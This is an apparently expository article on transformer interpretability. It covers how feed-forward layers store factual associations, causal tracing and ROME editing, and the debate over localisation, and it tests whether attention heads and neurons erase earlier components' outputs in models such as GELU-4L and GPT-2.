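A neuron's non-linearity can help stop one key from retrieving another key's value. If each neuron subtracts 0.6 from its match and returns zero when the result is negative, the first key produces 0.4v₁ and no v₂. But a paraphrase whose match with the first key is 0.7 then produces 0.1v₁, a quarter of the full response.

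But overlap doesn't always lead to wrong answers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) scores a layer's output by its dot product with each possible value, and counts a fact as stored if the right value scores highest. In the example, v₁ scores 1 and v₂ scores 0.6, so the matrix stores the first fact with a margin of 0.4.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. In a clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction. They repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its clean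 value, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. When the feed-forward outputs were held at their corrupted values, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer recovered the probability, so those early states must act through feed-forward blocks. The paper concludes that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result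 to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well.

Meng and colleagues also introduce Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer. ROME treats the matrix of output vectors, W, as a memory. The key is now the whole list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, so a fact is associated with a pattern over thousands of neurons. They average this key, k*, over several contexts. An optimiser then searches for an output v* that makes the model predict the new answer, say "Paris", while changing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible.

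The edited matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k* = v*. If k* has length 1, the smallest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. For any other key k, the result is

W′k = Wk + (k* · k)(v* − Wk*)

If a unit key k has a cosine of 0.6 with k*, the edit therefore shifts the answer for k by 0.6 times the change in the answer for k*. Suppose the edit gives k₁ a new value v₃, at right angles to v₁ and v₂. The answer for k₂ changes from v₂ + 0.6v₁ to 0.64v₂ + 0.6v₃. The right value, v₂, still scores highest, so an accuracy test would show no side effect. But its lead has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04, and a second edit that pushed another overlapping key towards v₃ could easily make v₃ score higher than v₂.

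ROME's full formula reduces this spillover by using a matrix C that records how the keys from ordinary text overlap:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If C contains only k₁ and k₂, an edit to k₁ no longer affects k₂, because two keys can be independent in two dimensions. With a third key (0, 1) in C, the edit shifts the answer for k₂ by 0.37 times the change and the answer for the third key by −0.29 times the change. A real layer has to handle far more keys than it has neurons, so its keys can't all be independent.

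Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After editing, the new answer was more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. In prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as well, but reduced that figure to 40.4%.

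ROME edits facts well on these tests. The results are weaker evidence about storage, because ROME optimises v* to make the model give the new answer. They show that the layer's output can control the answer, which might also be true of layers that had no part in recalling the original fact.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at nine layers. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit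 success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

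Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. It undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit to it succeeds, but it leaves the account of a single layer as an associative memory mostly intact. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token.

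Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to pick out 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a simple truthfulness vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful than adding one at random heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an edit with no restriction on location. They also tried 24 single heads at random. Five were each enough on their own, and a probe had rated none of these five highly. This study edited truthfulness rather than a single fact, but any editing study could make the same comparison with random locations.

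### Are the associations knowledge?

Dai and colleagues (2022) made a narrower claim, that a fact is stored in two to five "knowledge neurons". They searched for these neurons by gradually raising each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plurals "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which tends to appear with plural nouns but can also go with singular ones.

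These interventions usually did not change the model's choice. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of its choices. For facts, the knowledge-neuron method produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME succeeded far more often, but its edits were narrow. After an edit made GPT-2 XL answer that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still answered that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights hold "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

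When a method meant to find facts also finds grammar, this suggests that the search finds whatever makes a token more likely, and that facts and grammar may work in much the same way. The neurons could still hold facts. The low success rates would also be expected if an association were spread over many neurons. A better argument against fact storage is that edits fail to carry over to the reverse statement. A database record linking Canada and Ottawa can be looked up from either name, but a key-value association runs only from key to value. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that changing both directions takes two edits.

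It is reasonable to say that a model's weights "store" an association when they turn inputs about a certain subject into outputs that favour a certain answer. The word misleads when people picture something like a cache entry, which has one location, is separate from other records and can be deleted without side effects.

### One location or many

Defenders of localisation can point to a replication of the early-site finding. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated causal tracing on four models, two of them diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens from context on both sides. In all four, the feed-forward blocks in the early-to-middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and disabling those blocks supported the result.

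More precise targeting also does less damage to other facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that edits selected neurons. On LLaMA-2-13B, it scored 94.9 on one measure of how well other facts survive, compared with 48.0 for ROME, and its edits succeeded slightly more often. This suggests that location matters. But the edited neurons aren't necessarily the only place that holds the fact, and two of the three measures of whether an edit carries over to related questions stayed below 40. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) doesn't edit weights. It looks for neurons that respond to one entity regardless of the question about it, and tests them by changing their activations during a run.

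Recent work suggests that recalling one fact usually takes several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors at her name need no more processing, by copying that layer's output into every later layer and checking that the model still answered "German". They then tried skipping earlier layers, filling the gaps with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model answered "English", they had skipped too many layers. In their illustration, they could skip from the embedding to layer 4, and from there to layer 8.

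In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the paths for most facts included more than one layer, often with gaps between the layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may succeed at any stage the computation has to pass through, which would explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. This method does not show whether a layer on such a path holds part of the fact or only converts the vector into a form that another layer can use.

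*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring any one feed-forward layer had an effect of about 0.03 at most, while restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781. Adding the first attention layer raised it to 0.943. Eight separate effects of 0.03 would add up to only 0.24, so testing one layer at a time would have missed most of the feed-forward contribution.

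### Bits per parameter

It is possible to measure how much a whole model has stored without knowing where. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, count a text as memorised to the extent that the model helps to compress it. They trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and there are no patterns to learn. If a trained model gives a sequence the probability p, a compressor that uses the model needs −log₂ p bits for it, and the saving is what the model has memorised:

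memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p)

As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at a value proportional to the size of the model, about 3.6 bits per parameter. On average, models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits per parameter and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83, so doubling the space for each weight added only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible weights.

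Other set-ups give different figures, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a constant of transformers. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li with synthetic facts found about 2 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and found 2.00 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. For some smaller models, the result was zero on the largest training sets, because a sequence counted only if its compressed length fell below 704 bits.

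In theory, capacity should grow with model size because storing more facts takes more bits. Recording which of V possible answers is correct for each of F facts takes at least F log₂ V bits. A million facts with a thousand possible answers each therefore need about 10 million bits, or 5 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several experiments in which trained models need parameters roughly in proportion to this minimum.

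Morris and colleagues measured memorisation across all the weights together, including attention and embeddings, so their results can't show whether a particular component stores anything. They also used random strings for these measurements. On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and then memorised less of each one as they learned general patterns.

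### What an edit leaves behind

Unlike overwriting in a computer, editing a fact in a language model often leaves the old one recoverable. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trained a single sparse mask, which switches off a small part of the network, to undo a set of edits. The mask reversed more than 80% of those edits and 70% of edits it had not been trained on. The paper proposes that edited models attend too strongly to the edited subject, which keeps them from giving the original answer. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered old answers from edited models through prompts alone. Such recoveries need a control because, as Morris and colleagues note, people can make a language model produce almost any string.

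Edits also interfere with each other. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), some edits didn't work until after further training on another task. The suggested reason is that one edit raised the probability of "English", but another, aimed at "Russian", lowered it until the further training removed that second edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) found that reversing one edit is easier than reversing many at once, because the reversals also interfere with each other.

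However, an edit doesn't always leave the old fact intact. In one case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, further training removed the edited answer "Philadelphia", and the model then answered "London" instead of its original answer, "Paris". *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts generally survive further training less well than facts the model learned in the usual way, which suggests that an edit does not simply replace the old fact with a new one.

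Anyone who claims to have deleted a fact from the weights should compare the edited model with one that never learned it. If the same prompts, masks or further training produce the answer more easily in the edited model, some of the old association probably remains.

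## Testing whether an attention head erases another head's output

Elhage and colleagues meant erasure within a single run, when one component cancels what another wrote a few layers earlier. Two years after their paper, four independent researchers looked for a case of this by measuring the vectors in a running model. They present the case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024). An earlier version (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) has the same main results and the same four authors in a different order.

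The model is GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, trained it on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, and each layer has eight attention heads.

Janiak and colleagues define erasure as a sequence in which a component writes a vector to the residual stream, other components read and use it, and a later component reads it and writes its negative. They looked only for erasure that happens on all texts, not the conditional kind that the 2021 paper also mentions.

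### Following one head's output through the stream

To see whether a vector is still in the stream, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. If the stream is the sum of b and a vector at right angles to b, the ratio is 1. Suppose b = (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5). If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.1. A negative ratio means that later components have subtracted more in b's direction than the stream contained.

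The ratio of a sum is the sum of the ratios, so any change across a block equals the ratio of the block's own output, and one can divide it among the heads. But a and b aren't interchangeable, because only b's length appears in the formula. (One sentence in the published paper swaps them for the second step. The results make sense only if b is the output of the first head throughout.)

Janiak and colleagues computed the ratio for every head and feed-forward block on 300 random 1,024-token samples of the training data, and took the median over samples and positions. Head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero) stood out. Its ratio was close to 1 right after it wrote its output and stayed there until the end of layer 1, but was 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2.

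They picked L0H2 because it gave the most interesting result of all the components, so we can't infer from it how common erasure is, even in this model.

### Finding the heads that write against it

In the second step, they computed the ratio for each later component's output, again with L0H2's output as b. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. Together, their outputs had a median ratio of −0.907, so at a typical position these heads cancelled 90.7% of L0H2's output.

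The amount erased varied a good deal. In a quarter of cases the combined ratio was above −0.700, which leaves at least 30% of the vector if the ratio was 1 beforehand. In another quarter it was below −1.128, which leaves a remainder pointing the opposite way. Dao and colleagues believe most of this variation comes from position in the text and little from the text itself.

### Cutting the path between the heads

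A negative ratio could be a coincidence. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe a case in which an earlier component causes one later component to write a vector and another to write its opposite. The vectors cancel, but neither later component responds to the other, and Rushing and Nanda would not call this erasure.

The third step rules this out. With the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation held fixed, one can calculate the part of a layer-2 head's output at position j that comes from L0H2:

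part due to L0H2 = W_O W_V Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ Norm(oᵢ)

where oᵢ is L0H2's output at position i. Janiak and colleagues took L0H2's output away from what the six heads read as values. The queries and keys stayed as they were, and L0H2's output itself remained in the stream. If the heads cancel L0H2 because they read it, the cancelling should stop.

Cutting the path mostly prevented the erasure in layer 2. The ratio after that layer's attention block was 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure depends on this path. (If the ratio had been exactly 1 before layer 2, the two figures would give 90%.) With the path cut, the ratio still fell in later layers, so components there seem to do some cancelling too.

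This is good evidence that the six heads respond to L0H2, but it doesn't show how they cancel the right vector at each position. The formula adds up L0H2's outputs from many positions, and the result has to resemble its output at position j. That would happen if the heads attended mainly to their own position, as in the 2021 observation, or if L0H2 wrote nearly the same vector everywhere. In the second case, it wouldn't matter where the heads attended, because attention weights sum to one and an average of identical vectors is that same vector. The published paper gives no attention patterns for the six heads, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

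### Whether anything used the output first

The definition also requires that other components use L0H2's output before it is erased. The experiments do not test this, and Dao and colleagues list L0H2's function as an open question. They say only that L0H2 resembles a head that passes on positional information.

A direct test would subtract L0H2's output from the stream at the end of layer 1 and check whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the later layers no longer needed it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar test on two-layer models that sort lists. The experimenters removed the first attention layer's output from the stream right after the first feed-forward block had read it. By then the output was redundant, with some exceptions. In two of the exceptions, the second attention layer relied on parts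 of the stream that the feed-forward block had not passed on. So an attention layer's output can stop being useful while it is still in the stream, although in this test the experimenters removed it, not the model.

### What this does to direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much L0H2 favours one token over another by taking the dot product of L0H2's normalised output with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. This treats the output as if it reached the end of the model intact, but in GELU-4L most of it is gone after layer 2.

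To measure the error, Janiak and colleagues paired the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 samples of training text, which gave about 30,000 pairs. For each pair, they separately scored L0H2's output and the part of the six heads' output that depends on it. If the heads cancelled L0H2 perfectly, the two scores would have a correlation and a slope of −1. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope was −0.613, so the six heads cancel, on average, about 0.61 of each logit that L0H2 appears to contribute.

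That is less than one would expect from the vectors. Cutting the same path changed the projection ratio by 0.79. If the heads only wrote back 79% of L0H2's output with the sign reversed, the slope would therefore be about −0.79 and the correlation would be perfect. Either the fraction they cancel differs between positions, or they also write along other directions when they read L0H2's output. Both seem likely, and the second would mean that some of the content moves to other directions instead of disappearing.

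Janiak and colleagues also constructed prompts on which the score is especially misleading. They searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output and wrote a prompt for each of four:

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Model's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
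| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On these prompts, L0H2 has a direct logit attribution score of 0.25 to 1.0 logits in favour of the top prediction. Dao and colleagues equate this with making that token 1.28 to 2.7 times more likely than the runner-up. When they replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, its score hardly changed, but the same replacement greatly changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads. They conclude that L0H2 does not contribute directly to these predictions.

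The conclusion is probably right, but the replacement test doesn't support it. A head that writes the same vector on every text could still have a direct effect, by making "bottom" slightly more likely than "top" everywhere. The replacement test shows that L0H2's preference for "bottom" has nothing to do with cupboards, but only the cancellation shows that little of this preference reaches the output. Conversely, later heads could erase a head's output even if it depends heavily on the text and the head's score therefore changes a lot with the input.

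Cancellation is one of several sources of error in direct scores. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three for early heads, in order of severity: the final normalisation rescales the output, later heads amplify or cancel it, and feed-forward blocks transform it. The first two are linear, so a trained linear correction could in principle fix them. According to the paper, cancellation can also reverse the sign of a score. In GELU-4L, this might happen when the six heads subtract more than L0H2 wrote, so that what remains favours the other token.

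Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a head on many prompts with different correct answers. If a head always favours "bottom" over "top", its score is positive when "bottom" is right and equally negative when "top" is right, so its average score is near zero. They also recommend combining direct logit attribution with activation patching, which also captures how later layers respond. If later heads cancel a head's output, patching that head should have much less effect than you would expect from its direct score.

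### Is the cancelled output the same for every text?

The four prompts raise a question about whether "erases" is the right word. If L0H2's score for "bottom" is the same whatever the text, perhaps most of its output is too. The six heads would then mainly remove a near-constant, which carries little information about the prompt, and "erases" would overstate how much is lost.

This is an inference from four prompts, and the evidence from each is limited. Each score measures the output along only one direction in a 512-dimensional space, and only at the last token. The researchers chose the four tokens because L0H2's output consistently aligns with them, which favours directions along which the output is steady, and it could vary a lot along others. Because the replacement texts were the same length as the originals, the test could not detect any dependence on position.

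A direct measurement would be easy. Collect L0H2's output at position j over many texts, call the average m and the deviation of one text from it d, and compare their sizes:

average of ‖o‖² = ‖m‖² + average of ‖d‖²

The first term on the right is the part all texts share. Janiak and colleagues report how much the projection ratio varies, but not these two quantities.

The projection ratio can fall almost to zero while everything specific to the text survives. Suppose a head's output is m + d, where m has length 10 and d, the part specific to the text, has length 1 and is at right angles to m. If later heads write −0.9m, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.11, about the same as the 0.12 in GELU-4L. But d is unchanged, so any information it carries about the text is as available as before.

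### Why a mean replacement would be a better test

In the third step, the researchers zeroed L0H2's output in the input to the six heads. This removes both the constant part, m, and the part that depends on the text, d, so the cancelling stops whichever part the heads respond to. Replacing the output with m would remove only d, which would distinguish the two cases.

If L0H2's output is nearly constant, the heads still read m after the replacement and write −0.9m, so the ratio stays at 0.11. If instead m has length 1, d has length 10, and the heads normally cancel 90% of both, they write only −0.9m after the replacement. That is small compared with the whole output, so the ratio is near 1. A ratio that stays low would therefore suggest that the heads mostly cancel the constant part, and a ratio that goes back up would suggest that they mostly cancel content from the text.

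If m is large, the ratio would look the same whether the heads cancel only the constant or also the small d. To tell these cases apart, one would have to compute the projection ratio with d as b. In the first example, this ratio stays at 1 if the heads cancel only the constant and falls to 0.1 if they cancel 90% of both the constant and d.

The mean should be taken separately at each position, since L0H2 may well write something different at position 10 than at position 500. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses averages of this kind when it ablates whole blocks of small models, because they preserve the overall statistics of the activations but remove what depends on the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose instead the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. That is a sensible choice for measuring a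 component's importance, but the mean is the natural baseline for measuring how much of the output varies, as this test does.

A position-wise mean would still contain any information about position. If L0H2 is a positional head, removing its output could erase information about position rather than about the text. The loss of information might also be small, because GELU-4L adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream at the start.

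### What the projection ratio cannot show

The test's most serious weakness is that it misses content copied to another direction. Suppose a head reads b and writes −b + c, where c has the same length as b and is perpendicular to it. The ratio falls from 1 to 0, as it would after a complete deletion, but the content is now along c. If b varied with the text, c varies in the same way, and a later component that reads along c can use that content.

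This may happen often. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture and found that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream could predict 74% of a layer's update, as a median over layers. A rotation alone accounted for 63%. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it destroys no information, but it lowers the projection ratio of almost any vector an earlier layer wrote. A rotation of the whole stream seems unlikely to explain the GELU-4L result, because L0H2 stood out from the other components, but the six heads could still be moving L0H2's output in particular rather than erasing it.

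The ratio can also mislead when several components write the same vector, because it measures how much of b is in the stream regardless of which component wrote it. If three heads in layer 0 each wrote the same large constant, the ratio for each would be about 3, and later heads that removed the constant would appear to erase the output of all three. For L0H2, the ratio was close to 1 until layer 2, which suggests that other components added little along its direction on balance. But the ratio would also stay near 1 if one component removed the vector and another wrote it again.

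The ratio is also noisy when b is short. In 512 dimensions, a stream of length 100 that is unrelated to b will typically have a component of about 4.4 along b, either positive or negative. This changes the ratio by about 0.1 if b has length 44, but by about 1 if b has length 4.4. Taking a median over 300 texts removes much of this noise if it is equally likely to be positive or negative. A ratio from a single prompt is hard to interpret without knowing the length of b.

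### Copy suppression

A head may also oppose an earlier component's output to correct a prediction. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 Small that does this, and called the behaviour copy suppression. Suppose a text has mentioned Lisbon and the earlier layers predict "Lisbon" again. The head attends back to the earlier "Lisbon" and lowers that token's logit. A researcher who tracked the component that had raised the prediction would see its projection ratio fall and find a later head with a negative ratio, as in the first two steps of the GELU-4L study. But the head would be cancelling that output because the model had become too confident of "Lisbon", not to free room.

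The third step can distinguish copy suppression from clean-up. In copy suppression, the prediction enters the head through its query and determines where the head attends, while the negative vector comes from the value at the earlier "Lisbon". Cutting only the value path from the component that made the prediction would therefore leave most of the suppression in place. In GELU-4L, cutting the value path stopped most of the cancelling. One could also remove the earlier mention of Lisbon from the text. If the prediction remains, copy suppression should stop, but clean-up should continue as long as the vector is in the residual stream.

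It is unclear how many predictions depend on suppression of this kind. Oskin looked for it in six models, including GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. Removing the eight components that most suppressed the losing token made that token win in only 8–26% of pairs, and the same removal would have helped any other token as much. Removing eight components that promoted the winner changed the prediction in 30–72% of pairs. Oskin concludes that circuits for "not this token" are absent. This result doesn't contradict copy suppression. The losing token need not have appeared earlier in the text, and Oskin counts each of a head's 64 channels as a separate component, so removing eight would leave most of a suppressing head intact.

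### Self-repair

Clean-up can also look like self-repair, in which later components appear to make up for a component that a researcher has removed. Rushing and Nanda measured it in seven models, the largest of which was Llama-7B. They removed one head at a time, by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own direct score:

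self-repair = change in logit − change in direct score

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, there are 0.3 logits of self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

Erasure is one cause of self-repair. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure, and trace part of it to a few neurons in the last feed-forward block. Similarly, removing L0H2 from GELU-4L should produce apparent self-repair without any component compensating for the loss, because the six heads would stop subtracting about 0.61 logits for every logit of L0H2's direct score.

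Erasure can be distinguished from backup behavior by examining the later components in a normal run, before removing anything. If they already write against the head's output, and stop when it is removed, they are erasing it. A backup component does little in the normal run and starts contributing only after the removal. The GELU-4L study found its six heads in normal runs, so they are erasing heads.

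There is also self-repair that involves no later component at all. Removing a head usually makes the final stream shorter, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If S is the normalisation factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct score

If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15, and removing it reduces the final LayerNorm's scaling factor from S to S′ so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, across many layers, this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct score. Freezing the outputs of all later components would reveal this effect, because the logit would still recover. How often the factor falls also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one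 head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct score was highest, replacing the output with zeros reduced the factor every time, using the mean output did so on 98.75% of tokens, and using an output from another text did so on 90.66%.

Anti-erasure neurons differ from L0H2's erasers in ways that bear on whether their purpose is clean-up. Rushing and Nanda measured the cancelling only along the correct token's logit, which can't distinguish a neuron that moderates an overconfident prediction from one that removes a vector. Clean-up should remove the whole vector, including the parts that don't affect any likely token, and the projection ratio can check this. The set of neurons involved also varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested, whereas the six heads in GELU-4L consistently wrote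 against L0H2's output.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative explanation for such neurons, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and each layer adjusts that guess to reduce its error. If a canceller works this way, it should subtract more when the current guess is too high. A component that deletes information that has already been used would subtract the same share regardless of how good the guess was.

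### Larger models

Janiak and colleagues point out that they studied only one head in one model. As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the three-step test on a larger model. Dao and colleagues suggested starting with two earlier studies of other models. Those studies had reported high direct scores for early heads, which might be artefacts of erasure.

Across 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. So opposing writes are common in larger models as well. But two components can push a logit in opposite directions because they respond to different things in the text, and this total doesn't show whether either reads the other's output. Testing that would require the equivalent of cutting the value path.

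Oskin also found that early writes fade. In the 12-layer model, a vector added to the stream before the second layer kept about a tenth of its size along its original direction by the end, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The value of a tenth is close to the 0.12 for L0H2, but these writes were artificial, so training would not have led the model to remove them. According to Oskin, the bottom two layers remove the input token from its original direction but keep it along others. If so, the projection ratio would fall even though the token was still in the stream.

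## Testing whether neurons and layers delete what they read

Neurons are easier to survey for cancellation than attention heads. A neuron's input and output vectors both have d entries, so researchers can compare them in the weights without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some neurons manage memory, partly because they found neurons whose two vectors are nearly opposite. Other researchers have since compared the two vectors for every neuron in more than a dozen models. This comparison finds good candidates, but it can't show that any of them deletes something.

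### Why a negative cosine is not enough

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (w_in · w_out) / (‖w_in‖ ‖w_out‖)

A cosine of −1 means that the neuron writes in exactly the opposite direction to the one it reads. But the cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, which determine how much the neuron removes.

Take a neuron that reads a unit direction w and writes −αw for every unit it finds there. If the stream holds 4 along w, the neuron leaves 2 when α = 0.5, nothing when α = 1, and −2 when α = 1.5. The cosine is −1 each time. More generally, suppose that the neuron has no offset and that its activation simply equals its input. If the stream's component along the input direction is c before the write, it is afterwards

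c · (1 + w_in · w_out)

Complete removal therefore requires a dot product of −1, whatever the cosine is.

As with any block, the amount removed also depends on the scale of the stream. With α = 1, a component of 4 disappears if the stream's root mean square is 1, but half of it remains if the root mean square is 2.

Like an attention head, a neuron can cancel content in one direction while writing it to another. Suppose w_in has length 1, w_out has length 1.25, and the cosine between them is −0.8. Their dot product is −1, so the neuron cancels a component of 4 along w_in. Its output, which has length 5, also adds a component of 3 at right angles to w_in. A later head or neuron could read the content along this new direction at three quarters of its former strength.

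A neuron's threshold also affects whether it deletes what it reads. A ReLU neuron with α = 1 and an offset of −1 writes −(c − 1) when c is above 1 and nothing otherwise. This reduces any component above 1 to exactly 1, so the neuron caps the component rather than deleting it.

### Neurons in GPT-2 and OPT

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared each neuron's input and output vectors in two GPT-2-style models and in Pythia-160M, and recorded how often its activation was above zero. Almost all the neurons that fire very often have input and output vectors in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the layers. Chance can't explain the opposite directions, since two random vectors in 1,024 dimensions (the width of the largest of these models) usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.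 Across all neurons, cosines below about −0.8 or above about 0.8 hardly occur. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain why the frequently firing neurons have opposing vectors or why cosines beyond ±0.8 are so rare.

The limit of −0.8 means that the component of each output perpendicular to the direction the neuron reads is at least 60% as long as the output itself. Even the most strongly opposed neurons therefore write a substantial component that does not cancel anything along that direction.

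How often these neurons fire is also a clue to what they do. A neuron that corrects a wrong guess about "bank" should be inactive on most text, whereas one that fires on nearly every token behaves almost like a linear function and steadily shrinks the residual stream along one direction. It may be cancelling a component that is nearly the same for every text, as the six heads in GELU-4L may do.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, found many other early neurons that detect single tokens or short token sequences. Some of these neurons write in the direction opposite to that of the token that triggered them. This fits Oskin's finding that the bottom layers remove the input token from its original direction.

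Cancelling a token's embedding would improve GPT-2's predictions even if no other component needed the space. GPT-2 uses the same table for its embeddings and its unembedding, so an embedding left in the residual stream would tend to raise the probability of the same token coming next, and text seldom repeats a word immediately.

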